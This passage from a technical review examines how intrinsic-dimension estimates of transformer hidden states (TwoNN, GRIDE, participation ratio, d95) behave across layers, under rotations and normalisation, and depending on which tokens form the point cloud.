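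The result of zero is correct, but it shows a weakness in the definition more than in the estimates. A fine grid of dots printed on paper also has pointwise dimension zero, yet at any radius $r$ well above the spacing, the number of dots within $r$ grows as $r^2$, so it is useful to call the grid two-dimensional. With a vocabulary of 128,000, there are about $10^{102}$ sequences of 20 tokens, so a sample of 10,000 comes nowhere near the scale at which the dimension would appear to be zero.

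It also weakens the contradiction for language models. If the true dimension is zero at every layer, the theorem reduces to zero not exceeding zero. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that a good estimator's values should at least not rise from layer to layer. On text, an estimator that met this standard perfectly would always return zero.

### What rises instead

The estimates follow similar patterns in independently trained models, so the patterns must have a cause. Schulte and Rügamer ran 10,000 Wikipedia passages through Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B and kept the final token's state at every layer. They then applied GRIDE at six scales, from the first and second neighbours to the 32nd and 64th. Distances to all these neighbours grew with depth. In the early layers, near and far neighbours moved away by similar amounts, so the ratios between their distances moved towards 1 and the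 estimates rose. In later layers, the far neighbours moved away slightly faster, and the estimates fell a little.

It matters that the two distances grew by similar amounts rather than by similar factors, because TwoNN uses only their ratio. Suppose every point has its first neighbour at distance 10 and its second at 10.5. The ratio is 1.05, and TwoNN's averaging formula gives a dimension of about 20. Adding 10 to both distances lowers the ratio to 1.025 and raises the estimate to about 40. Doubling both distances instead leaves the ratio and the estimate unchanged.

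Schulte and Rügamer then looked for the cause of the changes between layers. The hidden width can't explain them, because it is constant within each model. The average cosine similarity between states hardly varied with depth, staying around 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and 0.8 in Pythia. The vectors did get longer, in much the same pattern as the neighbour distances, and they suggest that this expansion drives the estimates. The expansion has to be uneven to have any effect, because multiplying every vector by the same factor leaves the ratios between distances unchanged. In their convolutional image networks, the vectors mostly became shorter with depth, but the estimates still rose in the early layers.

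The GRIDE estimates most closely matched the entropy of the eigenvalue spectrum, a linear measure equal to the logarithm of the effective rank based on eigenvalue shares. In all three language models, this entropy rose strongly in the early layers and fell in the later ones, much as the estimates did. Schulte and Rügamer found a similar match in vision transformers and convolutional networks. They propose that the estimates reflect how widely the variance spreads across straight directions.

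This comparison of curves doesn't include an experiment that changes one quantity and measures the effect on the other. The two quantities can also differ. The closed curve in 100 coordinates from the first section spreads its variance evenly over 100 directions, but with enough points on it, a neighbour-based estimate would be 1. Clouds of hidden states are probably so sparse that each neighbourhood includes much of the overall shape, which blurs the distinction.

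### Estimates at a finite distance

The theorem concerns a limit that no estimator reaches. In the proof, $\ln L$ becomes negligible only when the radius is tiny compared with $1/L$, and $L$ may be enormous. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained transformers of 145 million parameters with a guaranteed upper bound on $L$. With the bound below 10, a model predicted 21% of tokens correctly. To match the 39% of an ordinary model, they had to let the bound rise to $10^{264}$. That model operated far from the worst case, and its largest activation on a big batch of text was only 160. Still, knowing only that $L$ is finite guarantees very little about distances that anyone can measure.

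Estimates can rise even if the layer stretches nothing. Suppose 1,000 points are scattered over a strip of length 1 and width 0.0001. Neighbours along the strip are typically about 0.001 apart, ten times the strip's width, so the cloud looks like a line and TwoNN gives a value close to 1. If the layer then shrinks the long side to 0.0001 and leaves the short side alone, no two points move apart, so $L = 1$, but the cloud becomes a small square and TwoNN gives about 2. The pointwise dimension is 2 before and after, as the theorem requires. The estimate rises because the spacing between neighbours is no longer large compared with the strip's width.

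*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) similarly attributes rising estimates near a network's input to one stretched coordinate hiding the others when there are finitely many points. In images, that coordinate might be overall brightness. Two photographs of the same cup, one in sunshine and one in shade, differ more in their pixel values than photographs of two different cups in the same light. Researchers who first saw the rise in image networks conjectured that it happens because early layers discard brightness and contrast. *Prune and distill* (2022) supports this with recordings from four areas of the rat's visual cortex, a pathway known to discard such information. TwoNN estimates rose over the first three areas and fell in the last.

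On this account, the estimate rises because the network has made the large differences between inputs more even, so that neighbours now differ in more ways at the distances the sample can resolve. Schulte and Rügamer are right that the number of coordinates needed to describe the surface has not increased. But they go too far in treating that number as the only thing an estimate could track, and their own entropy result suggests a better interpretation.

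### The final token's state is only part of the input

The theorem needs each cloud to be a Lipschitz image of the one before. In a convolutional network this holds, because a layer's complete output depends only on the previous layer's complete output. It does not hold for the final token in a transformer. If $h_t^{(\ell)}$ is the state of token $t$ after layer $\ell$ and the text has $T$ tokens, then

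$$h_T^{(\ell+1)} = F\big(h_1^{(\ell)}, h_2^{(\ell)}, \ldots, h_T^{(\ell)}\big).$$

Two texts can have identical final-token states at one layer and different ones at the next, so the next layer's final-token states are not a function of the current ones alone. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) explicitly treats a transformer as a map with two inputs, a query token and its context, and bounds the sensitivity to each separately.

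By the theorem, the last-token cloud can never have a higher dimension than the complete input, but its dimension can rise within that limit. Suppose every text has two tokens, the last token is always the same, and the first token's vector could lie anywhere on a flat sheet. Before the first layer, the last-token cloud is a single point, with dimension 0. Attention then adds to the last token's state a vector that depends on the first token, so the cloud can become two-dimensional, which is the dimension the two states together had from the start.

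In their own vision transformers, for example, Schulte and Rügamer recorded the state of a special token that summarises the image. Its starting vector is the same for every image, so its dimension before the first layer is zero. If images form a continuum, as Schulte and Rügamer assume, that dimension has to rise for the token to reflect continuous differences between images.

This objection is an inference from the architecture rather than a published result. Schulte and Rügamer explain that a token's state depends on all earlier positions, but still describe the rise in last-token estimates as a violation of the theorem. Their appendices don't discuss this dependence or the effect of measuring at a finite distance.

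*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different prompts almost surely lead to different final-token states at the end of the network. The proof assumes smooth activation functions, random initial weights and ordinary gradient training. Two prompts could still collide if, for example, someone gave two words identical embeddings by hand, but the paper reports no collisions in billions of comparisons on six language models. The final token's state therefore goes from identifying only that token, before the first layer, to identifying the entire prompt at the end. In the smallest GPT-2 model, the minimum distance between final-token states also grew with depth, which fits the separation that Schulte and Rügamer observed. These results don't show that the states have many dimensions, because points along a single line can all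 be distinct.

### Changing coordinates without changing the model

A second group of theorems concerns whether a statistic describes the model or the axes used to represent its states. The residual stream has no privileged basis, so a statistic that changes under rotation partly describes an arbitrary choice of axes. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (Karasan, 2026) turns this into a test. In models that use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root-mean-square size, any rotation of the states preserves the model's function, with the weights adjusted to match. LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates, so only rotations that leave the direction $(1,1,\ldots,1)$ in place preserve the function.

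Karasan applied the test to parallel analysis, a method that replaces a fixed threshold such as 95% with a comparison against shuffled data:

1. Compute the eigenvalues of the cloud's covariance matrix.
2. Shuffle each column independently and compute the eigenvalues again. Repeat this, 50 times in Karasan's main setting.
3. For each position in the ranking, take the 95th percentile of the shuffled eigenvalues as the threshold.
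4. Count components from the largest down, and stop at the first that does not exceed its threshold.

Shuffling keeps each column's variance and, on average, removes the covariances between columns, so the average shuffled covariance matrix keeps only the diagonal of the original. Rotating the data changes that diagonal but not the eigenvalues of the original matrix.

A large cloud with the covariance matrix of the four-point example, 5 on the diagonal and 4 off it, has eigenvalues 9 and 1. After shuffling, both eigenvalues are close to 5. The observed 9 is well above that and the observed 1 is below it, so the count is 1. If the cloud is rotated by 45 degrees, its columns have variances 9 and 1. Every shuffle preserves these variances, so the largest shuffled eigenvalue is always at least 9. The observed 9 does not exceed it, so the count is 0.

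Karasan tested five language models with up to 1.7 billion parameters on passages retrieved to answer questions. In the cleanest comparison, which used four of the models and only centred the states, a rotation changed the count for 1,141 of 1,200 passages. Rotation left the observed eigenvalues unchanged apart from rounding error, so only the shuffled reference could have changed the counts. Rerunning the whole procedure with a new random seed and no rotation changed only 74 counts.

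The complete procedure also standardises each coordinate. Across all five models, the median count was 39 before rotation and 37 after it, and the count typically changed by 2. That change hardly matters for a rough estimate of how many components a passage needs. But Karasan then used the selected components to decide whether a passage contained the evidence for an answer. In the median comparison, rotation reversed 26% of those decisions, while the new random seed reversed none.

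Standardising removes the effect of unequal column variances on the average shuffled matrix, but it introduces its own dependence on the axes. Karasan also proves that no other shuffle solves the problem in models that allow every rotation. If a reference method uses only the data, preserves the distribution of values in every column, and rotates along with the data, it must also preserve the distribution along every direction. Those distributions together determine the whole cloud, so the method can only return the original points in a different order, with all their correlations intact. A Gaussian cloud with equal variance in every direction avoids the problem because it does not preserve the exact column distributions.

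### Which changes the other measures survive

Rotation preserves singular values and distances, so d95, the participation ratio and the nearest-neighbour estimates all pass Karasan's test. Karasan confirmed this for a score based on the smallest number of components that hold 90% of the variance. Rotation changed this score by less than one ten-millionth, and the score separated passages with and without evidence about as well as the one from parallel analysis.

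Like rotations, some rescalings of individual coordinates leave a model's outputs unchanged, but these rescalings can change d95. An MLP unit with a ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, can produce values ten times as large if the next matrix divides them by ten. Rescaling one of two uncorrelated units with equal variance in this way gives it 99% of their total variance, and d95 falls from 2 to 1. The same issue affects states recorded after RMSNorm, which multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. Moving those factors into the following weights rescales the recorded coordinates without affecting the output.

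LayerNorm leaves even more freedom to change the residual stream without changing the model's predictions. Every layer subtracts the coordinates' average when it reads the stream, so whatever lies along $(1,1,\ldots,1)$ has no effect on those predictions. Altered weights could add large, varying amounts in that direction, which could bring d95 down to 1 and change which states are neighbours.

| Change to the states | d95 | Neighbour-based estimates | Parallel analysis, centring only |
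|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Same | Same | Can change |
| One factor for all coordinates | Same | Same | Same |
| A different factor for each coordinate | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| Varying amounts along $(1,\ldots,1)$ | Can change | Can change | Can change |

In the third row, the pointwise dimension would not change as long as no factor is zero, because the map and its inverse are then both Lipschitz. The estimate can still change, because stretching one coordinate alters which directions are detectable at the scale of the distances between sampled points.

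### Readings that remain legitimate

A nearest-neighbour estimate can show, for example, that among 10,000 final-token states, the distances to the 32nd and 64th neighbours have the ratios we would expect in a uniform 15-dimensional cloud. This describes the data at a particular scale, and the estimate can rise from one layer to the next without contradicting any theorem. The further claim that the model places text on a 15-dimensional manifold has no literal meaning in the limit of small distances, where the dimension of text is zero. It could be a fair approximation over a range of distances, but that requires evidence that the estimate is stable over that range and no longer depends on the number of points.

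What an intrinsic dimension estimate describes depends on the size of the neighbourhoods used to compute it. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) estimated the dimension of hidden states for texts that ended in a controlled set of nouns. Small neighbourhoods contained mostly texts with the same final noun, so the estimate reflected how context alters one word. Larger neighbourhoods included other nouns, so the estimate reflected how the model arranges different words. Both estimates peaked in the middle layers, but comparing one with the other would be a mistake because they describe different properties of the hidden states.

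An estimator's ability to compare dimensions needs to be tested separately. *Why We Need New Benchmarks for Local Intrinsic Dimension Estimation* (Tempczyk et al., 2026) applies transformations that change the dimension by a known amount, then checks whether the estimate reflects the change. This works even when the starting dimension is unknown. Leading methods fail some of these tests, and good results on simple shapes do not carry over to other kinds of data.

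The Lipschitz theorem does not limit d95 in this way, and d95 can rise between layers without any rise in intrinsic dimension. For example, the 100-coordinate curve is the image of a line segment under a map that stretches distances by at most a factor of 207. The map raises d95 from 1 to 95, while the intrinsic dimension stays at 1.

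## Surveys across layers: what changes with depth

Nearest-neighbour estimates usually rise over the early layers of a transformer and fall over the later ones. Several teams have found this hump in models of text, proteins and images. Schulte and Rügamer object that the true dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next, and researchers disagree about what the hump means. The hump is also less universal than many papers suggest, since some linear measures are lowest in the middle layers, where nearest-neighbour estimates peak.

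### From proteins and images to text

Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, studied ESM-2, a family of Meta models trained on protein sequences, and iGPT, an OpenAI model that generates images pixel by pixel. They averaged the token vectors of each protein or image into one point and applied TwoNN at every layer. In three ESM-2 models of increasing size, the estimate rose to peaks of 20, 25 and 32, then fell to a plateau between 5 and 7. In the image models it also rose and fell, sometimes with a second, shallower peak in later layers.

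Valeriani and colleagues found that a point's nearest neighbours were most closely related to it after the first peak, where the dimension estimate was at its minimum. For proteins, for example, they checked whether the neighbours were distant evolutionary relatives. They therefore suggested using this minimum to find the most informative layer without labelled data. *Towards Understanding the Shape of Representations in Protein Language Models* (2025) later found the same expansion and contraction in protein models with a different measure of dimension.

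Cheng and colleagues did a similar survey for text. Their five models (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and OPT-6.7B) all have 32 layers and a hidden width of 4,096. They drew 50,000 sequences of 20 tokens from each of three corpora: novels, Wikipedia articles and the Pile, a broad mixture of text. They split each set into five parts of 10,000 sequences and applied GRIDE to the last-token hidden states from each part.

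The estimates were on the order of ten in every model. In four of the five models, the first peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20, while in OPT it ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five models had a second peak near the final layer, which was usually smaller than the first but equally high in OLMo. The two models tested on 128-token sequences gave very similar results at that length.

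Two comparisons suggest that the peak depends on what the model has learned. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the tokens of each corpus, the estimates stayed low at every layer. An untrained Pythia model also had no peak on normal text. Over training, the estimates grew and the profile across layers became more peaked.

Differences in scale complicate these comparisons, because Cheng and colleagues chose GRIDE's $k$ by eye for each combination of model and text. The value often differed between shuffled and normal text. But on the novels, it was the same for both in OPT (16) and in Pythia (32), and the normal text still had the higher peak. For the earliest Pythia checkpoint, $k$ was 4 on two of the corpora, compared with 32 or 64 later. Small neighbourhoods tend to raise estimates, so this difference would more likely hide growth over training than create it.

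The heights of different models' peaks are harder to compare because Mistral's $k$ was four times OPT's on every corpus, although doubling or halving $k$ hardly changed the profiles.

Joshi and colleagues surveyed 28 models with up to 13 billion parameters on ten sets of multiple-choice questions. They recorded the vector at the last token of each prompt in two places: the output of each layer's MLP, and the residual stream after that output has been added. The intrinsic dimension of the MLP output had a clear hump across layers, while that of the residual stream changed more smoothly, often in one direction. The MLP output is only an update to the hidden state, so this survey's sharpest humps are not directly comparable with those of Cheng and colleagues. On simpler prompts, which asked for a sum or for a year later than a given one, the residual stream of Pythia models did, however, develop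 a hump during training.

In March 2026, Mabrok reported an "hourglass" profile in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*. The name is confusing because an hourglass is narrowest in the middle, but these estimates are highest in the middle layers. Mabrok used six models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters and kept the state of every token in Wikipedia passages, instead of one state per text.

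| Survey | Points in each cloud | Vector recorded | Estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valeriani and colleagues | One average per protein or image | After each layer's first normalisation | TwoNN |
| Cheng and colleagues | 10,000 last tokens | Residual stream | GRIDE, $k$ from 16 to 128 on normal text |
| Joshi and colleagues | 872 to 7,600 last tokens | MLP output and residual stream | Levina-Bickel, TwoNN, GRIDE with $k=20$ |
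| *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* | About 1,800 tokens from running text | Residual stream | TwoNN, Levina-Bickel |

The hump appears under all four designs, so it doesn't depend on one estimator or one way of choosing tokens. The humps' heights can't be compared across rows.

### What the peak layers contain

Cheng and colleagues used several tests to find out what happens at the peak. In the first, they found each text's nearest neighbour at one layer and looked up that neighbour's rank by distance at another layer. The information imbalance is the average rank multiplied by $2/N$, where $N$ is the number of texts. It is close to 0 if neighbours at the first layer are still neighbours at the second, and close to 1 if they are no nearer than random texts. With 10,000 texts, a value of 0.1 means an average rank of 500.

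The imbalance from the peak layers to the input layer was high, so texts that were neighbours at the peak were mostly not neighbours at the input. The imbalance between the peak layers of different models was often below 0.1, so models from different developers arrange the same texts in similar ways at these layers.

The researchers also trained small classifiers, known as probes, on the states at each layer. Accuracy fell before or during the peak on two tasks that tested superficial information, the length of a sentence and which of 1,000 words it contained. Three other tasks required the probe to detect two swapped words, two clauses in the wrong order, or a word that made no sense in its sentence. Accuracy on these reached or nearly reached its maximum within the peak and generally stayed at that level. The performance of simple classifiers for the sentiment of film reviews and for toxic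 comments levelled off in the same layers.

OPT provides the best evidence that the peak in intrinsic dimension and the improvement in probe accuracy are linked. Its peak comes about ten layers later than in the other models, and its probes also reach their best accuracy later. If the timing depended only on depth, OPT's probes should have improved at the same layers as in the other models.

The link with model quality is weaker. Across 15 combinations of model and corpus, models that predicted text better tended to have higher peaks (a rank correlation of 0.46, $p = 0.09$) and earlier ones (0.65, $p = 0.01$). But the 15 combinations involve only five models and are not independent, so the p-values overstate the evidence. The start of a peak also depends on a convention. Cheng and colleagues end the peak at the inflection point after the maximum, then start it at the last layer before the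 maximum with at least that value.

The results of Cheng and colleagues appear to contradict those of Valeriani and colleagues. Cheng's group found that meaning becomes available in text models while the dimension is high, whereas Valeriani's group found it clearest in protein and image models after the dimension had fallen. Cheng's group suggests that the methods may explain part of the difference, because Valeriani's group averaged over tokens and judged meaning by nearest neighbours.

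A simple calculation shows why the second of these choices could matter. Suppose two categories differ in one coordinate, which is $+1$ for one and $-1$ for the other, and there are $m$ irrelevant coordinates, each with variance 1. The squared distance between two points is larger by 4 if they belong to different categories. The irrelevant coordinates add about $2m$ to every squared distance, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{8m}$. With 5 irrelevant coordinates, the standard deviation is about 6, so the category has a noticeable effect on which points are neighbours. With 30, it is about 15, and the category is much harder to detect. In both cases, a trained probe can read the one coordinate that matters.

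The two findings may therefore be compatible. A probe could find the information at the peak, as soon as the model computes it, while a point's neighbours would reflect it only after other differences had shrunk. Cheng and colleagues' probes stayed accurate after the peak, as we would expect if this were right. Running both tests on the same point clouds would show whether the disagreement comes from the method or from a real difference between text models and protein and image models.

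Joshi and colleagues looked for the layer at which the model settles on an answer. They took the residual stream at each layer, applied the model's final normalisation and output matrix, and checked whether the correct option scored highest. On questions from MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark, the sharpest rise in accuracy always came after the peak in dimension. On questions about cause and effect, the peak was sharper than on MMLU, and accuracy rose as the dimension fell. Joshi and colleagues call the evidence correlational. An intermediate layer might also encode the answer in directions that the output matrix does not map to the correct option, so this method can place the decision at too late a layer.

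They found no consistent correlation between the dimension at the last layer and accuracy. Among Llama models, the correlation ranged from $-0.72$ on film-review sentiment to $-0.02$ on humanities questions. Among all models that did better than chance, it ranged from $-0.81$ to $+0.25$, depending on the questions.

### Same shape, different levels

Joshi and colleagues ran four nearest-neighbour estimators: Levina-Bickel with arithmetic averaging, Levina-Bickel with harmonic averaging, TwoNN, and GRIDE. All four showed similar trends across layers, which suggests that the trends don't depend much on the choice of formula. But the four results aren't independent, because the estimators all use the same distances. Anything that distorts the distances at one layer, such as clusters or a few hidden states of extreme length, could affect all of them.

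The levels do differ, as Mabrok's results show. The peak values leave out the embedding layer, where the Levina-Bickel estimates were inflated.

| Model | Layers | TwoNN, peak | Levina-Bickel, peak | Levina-Bickel, final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12 | 19.2 | 23.1 | 11.2 |
| OPT-125M | 12 | 19.5 | 25.0 | 15.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 21.7 | 27.0 | 17.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 20.2 | 27.0 | 14.7 |
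| OPT-1.3B | 24 | 20.9 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 22.1 | 29.8 | 14.1 |

The Levina-Bickel peaks are 20% to 39% higher than the TwoNN peaks. Arithmetic averaging can't easily explain a gap this large, since it adds only about 12% with 10 neighbours and 5% with 20. On the uniform clouds of known dimension discussed earlier, the Levina-Bickel estimate was lower than the TwoNN estimate.

One possible cause is repetition. In running text, a token's nearest neighbour may be the same word in a very similar context, and much closer than any other state. This makes the ratio of the second distance to the first unusually large, which lowers the TwoNN estimate. The Levina-Bickel estimator uses more neighbours, so a single very close one has less influence on it. If this is right, the gap between the two estimates should shrink in a point cloud with one token per text.

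The gap also varies between models. TwoNN gives GPT-2 XL a lower peak than Pythia-160M, but Levina-Bickel gives them equal peaks. Small differences between models can therefore depend on the estimator even when the curves have the same shape.

### Where linear measures peak

Some linear measures follow the same hump, including the participation ratio that Chun and colleagues computed for Llama 3 and the spectral entropy that Schulte and Rügamer tracked. *Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA* (2026) found that MLP activations from the middle layers were the hardest to reconstruct from a small share of the principal components. This profile hardly depended on the text. Across five English corpora and one Chinese corpus, the correlation between any two profiles was at least 0.94.

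Other surveys found different trends with depth. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) measured seven models on text about short and long time horizons. In five of them, the TwoNN estimate fell with depth. The effective rank of the whole point cloud rose, while the participation ratio was high in the early and late layers and low in the middle. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) counted the principal components needed to explain 50%, 70% and 90% of the variance. In the middle layers, the trend in GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia models was the opposite of that in BERT, Gemma and Llama models.

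Effective rank can rise with depth while the TwoNN estimate falls. Suppose later layers sort the states into 100 tight clusters, spread out in many directions, and the states within each cluster vary in only three ways. If each cluster holds enough points, TwoNN gives about 3. A linear measure such as effective rank, computed over all the states, mainly counts the directions between clusters, and there can be up to 99 of those.

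The participation ratio can dip in the middle layers because a single direction there sometimes holds most of the variance. If the first component has a share $p_1$ of the variance, the participation ratio lies between $1/p_1$ and $1/p_1^2$. We can apply these bounds to the Pythia-160M figures from *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, discussed earlier.

| Place in Pythia-160M | Share of first component | Possible participation ratio |
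|---|---|---|
| After the first layer | 10% | 10 to 100 |
| Four middle layers | 92–93% | 1.1 to 1.2 |
| After the last layer | 64% | 1.6 to 2.4 |
| After the final normalisation | 6% | 17 to 278 |

The participation ratio falls to almost 1 in the middle of the network. In the same model, though on different text, Mabrok's TwoNN estimate peaked in the middle layers at 21.7. Both results make sense if a few outlying states account for most of the variance, because those states dominate the covariance matrix but are nearest neighbours to hardly any of the others. A survey's linear estimates across layers may then depend heavily on whether its sample includes such states.

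Even two linear measures can peak in different places. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports three measures for TabPFNv2, a transformer that classifies the rows of a table rather than text. The values are averages over 49 datasets. Four of the 12 blocks, as the paper calls the layers, show the pattern:

| Block | TwoNN | Effective rank | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
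| 0 | 4.6 | 40.4 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 8.8 | 42.0 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 10.2 | 1.5 |
| 11 | 4.8 | 25.2 | 3.3 |

The effective rank and TwoNN are highest at block 1, while the participation ratio falls there and reaches its maximum only at the end. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) explains why the two linear measures, effective rank and participation ratio, can disagree. The effective rank uses entropy, which gives more weight to the long tail of small eigenvalues, whereas the participation ratio squares each eigenvalue's share of the total and so depends mostly on the largest ones. A layer that adds many weak directions while strengthening the main one can therefore raise the effective rank and lower the participation ratio.

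### The first and last points of the curve

Whether a survey's last point includes the model's final normalisation depends on the software. Cheng and colleagues used Hugging Face's library, which many researchers use to run open models. For the models they surveyed, the library applies the final normalisation to the last hidden state in its list but not to the earlier ones. Joshi and colleagues used TransformerLens, a library for studying model internals, which records the residual stream after the last layer without the final normalisation.

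In the table for Pythia-160M, the participation ratio, a linear measure, is at most about 2.4 before the final normalisation and at least about 17 after it. Someone who plotted the Hugging Face states would see a steep rise at the end and might attribute it to the last layer rather than to the normalisation.

The effect on nearest-neighbour estimates is less predictable. Dividing each state by its length fixes that length, which can remove at most one dimension from a smooth surface, but the estimate may change by much more. For example, if the states differ mainly in length, the cloud looks like a thin streak at the scale of the sampled points, and normalising it exposes the other directions. None of these surveys measured the final point both with and without normalisation. But normalisation affects only that point, so it cannot account for a second peak that spans several layers.

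*What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) tested the effect of normalisation separately, although on a different quantity, the share of tokens that a decoder could recover from the hidden states. Normalising the states raised recovery from 21% to 32% at layer 11 but lowered it from 11.6% to 7.2% at layer 5. Part of the jump at the end of that network therefore came from the normalisation, but normalising every layer would not be a neutral way to compare them.

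The output matrix and the learned factors in the final normalisation also change how variance is shared among directions. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) compared the final hidden states with the outputs computed from them and found that the distinction between parts of speech accounted for a larger share of the structure in the outputs than in the hidden states.

Hugging Face's list of hidden states begins with the embeddings, the vectors that the model looks up before the first layer, so a 32-layer model has 33 entries. "Layer 16" can therefore mean the state after 15 layers if the count starts at one, or after 16 if it starts at zero.

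The embedding entry for a last-token cloud also reflects almost nothing about the text. In Llama, Mistral, Pythia and OLMo, it depends only on which token comes last. If 100 of 10,000 sequences end in the same token, those 100 points coincide. Each point's 32nd and 64th neighbours are then at distance zero, so the ratio GRIDE uses is undefined. In Joshi and colleagues' survey, every prompt ends with "Answer:", so in such models the whole cloud is a single point at this stage. Similarly, all three measures are zero before the first block in TabPFNv2.

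Including the embedding layer could therefore add a misleading low point or, as in Mabrok's Levina-Bickel estimates, a misleading high one. It is safer to report that layer separately and look for a peak only after the first layer.

### How the choice of layer can reverse a ranking

Researchers who compare models often want one number for each, so they have to choose a layer or combine several. In Mabrok's table, the choice of layer can reverse the ranking of two models. Pythia-1B has a higher Levina-Bickel estimate than Pythia-160M at the peak (29.8 against 27.0) but a lower one at the final layer (14.1 against 17.4). The order of the two OPT models also reverses, whereas GPT-2 XL stays above GPT-2.

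Among the six models, Pythia-1B drops from first place at the peak to fifth at the final layer. Of the 15 pairs of models, 8 change order and one is tied at the peak. Some of these reversals involve differences of only 0.1 and would probably not hold in a new sample of text, but the two Pythia models differ by about 3 at both points, in opposite directions. A researcher who compared only final layers could therefore conclude that the larger Pythia model compresses its states more, when comparing only peaks would suggest the opposite.

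The ranking of models at a fixed layer also depends on the prompts. At the last layer's MLP output, Joshi and colleagues estimated a dimension of 26.3 for Llama-2-13B on questions about cause and effect, the second-highest among 19 models. On film reviews, they estimated 12.6 for the same model, the second-lowest. The two sets have almost the same number of questions, so sample size does not explain the change.

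Comparing models at the same layer number can also be misleading. Layer 12 is the end of GPT-2 but only a quarter of the way through GPT-2 XL. Valeriani and colleagues and Joshi and colleagues compare models by relative depth, the layer number divided by the number of layers. This lines up the two ends of each network but not necessarily the stages in between. The five models in Cheng and colleagues' survey all have 32 layers, so the same layer number is also the same relative depth, yet OPT peaks much later than the others. At layer 12, the other four models are in their high-dimensional phase and OPT has not yet entered it, although OPT's peak is one of the two highest.

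Averaging over a band of middle layers reduces noise but has the same weakness. An average over layers 8 to 16 would cover much of the peak in four of the models and miss it entirely in OPT.

An average across layers also depends on how the layers are weighted. *Intention Collapse* computes the participation ratio at each layer, then averages the results, weighting each layer by its variance. If one layer has a participation ratio of 60 and a total variance of 1, and a later layer has a ratio of 20 and a variance of 9, the plain average is 40 but the weighted average is 24. In language models whose hidden states grow in norm with depth, the weighted average can mostly reflect the last few layers. Two models whose participation ratios match at each layer could then receive different scores because the states of one grow faster.

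## Which tokens go into the cloud: controlled experiments on the input

Even at one layer of one model, a researcher must choose which hidden states to measure. Most studies use the last token of many texts, all the tokens of one text, a random sample of tokens from many texts, or the average over each text. This choice can reverse a result. For example, shuffling the words of a text lowers the estimated dimension when the cloud contains the last token of many texts, but raises it when the cloud contains all the tokens of one text.

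### Four clouds from the same hidden states

Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, split each hidden state into four parts. For the token at position $t$ of text $c$,

$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \mathrm{pos}_t + \mathrm{ctx}_c + \mathrm{resid}_{c,t}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all states. The position part, $\mathrm{pos}_t$, is the average deviation from $\mu$ at position $t$, and the context part, $\mathrm{ctx}_c$, is the average deviation within text $c$. The residual is what remains, including most of the effect of the individual word. If all texts have the same length, the four clouds differ as follows.

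| Cloud | What varies | What stays constant |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of each text | Context, residual | Position |
| All tokens of one text | Position, residual | Context |
| Random tokens from many texts | Position, context, residual | Only the overall average |
| Average over each text | Context | Position; the residuals cancel |

Averaging the tokens in each text can greatly lower the dimension. Suppose texts differ in 5 directions, and individual tokens also vary independently in 100 others, with a variance of 1 in each direction. A cloud with one token per text has a participation ratio of 105. Averaging over 100 tokens per text divides the token-level variance by 100, and the participation ratio falls to about 7.

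An average may also be more consistent across models than a last-token state. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) studies colour representations rather than dimension, but it compares ways of reducing a description to one vector. Averages and coordinate-wise maxima behaved similarly across model families, while last-token states could be unstable and depended on the model. The choice of tokens to average also matters. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) mainly averages over 128 tokens that the model has generated and leaves out the prompt, whereas most surveys average over text that the model has only read.

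### Nouns, prepositions and the number of distinct words

A last-token cloud keeps position constant if the texts have equal lengths, but the final word still varies. In August 2026, Osman and colleagues published a controlled test of how much this variation matters. They cut English Wikipedia articles into about 84 million samples of four consecutive sentences and ended each sample at a random word in the fourth sentence, so the model always had at least three full sentences of context.

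Osman and colleagues found that the number of different words in a sample can change which word class has the higher dimension. They first measured the last-token states of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, using 10,000 samples for each word class. Nouns had a much higher dimension than prepositions at nearly every layer, but the noun samples contained more than 2,600 different words and the preposition samples only about 43. When they used 25 words from each class, with 400 samples per word, prepositions had the higher dimension. The first result is therefore weak evidence that nouns need more dimensions because their meanings are richer.

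To study the effect of variety alone, they then built eleven datasets of 10,000 samples each, all ending in nouns. One dataset used a single noun, and the others used 25, 50, 100, 250, 500, 1,000, 1,250, 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 different nouns, each equally often. The preceding sentences differed throughout. They drew every dataset four times with the same nouns but new samples, and the estimates hardly changed between draws.

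### Deriving the switch at N/k

Osman and colleagues used GRIDE at six scales, with $k$ equal to 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512. In their notation, $k$ is the rank of the farther of the two neighbours that GRIDE compares, and the nearer one has rank $k/2$.

Let $N$ be the number of samples, $n$ the number of distinct final words, and $m = N/n$ the number of samples per word. Each state then has $m-1$ companions with the same final word. If these companions are closer to it than any other state, they are its first $m-1$ neighbours, and the $m$-th neighbour is the first with a different final word. This gives three cases:

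- If $k < m$, both distances lie within the cloud of a single word. The estimate describes how context changes that word's state, which Osman and colleagues call the local regime.
- If $k/2 < m \le k$, the nearer neighbour has the same final word and the farther one has a different word.
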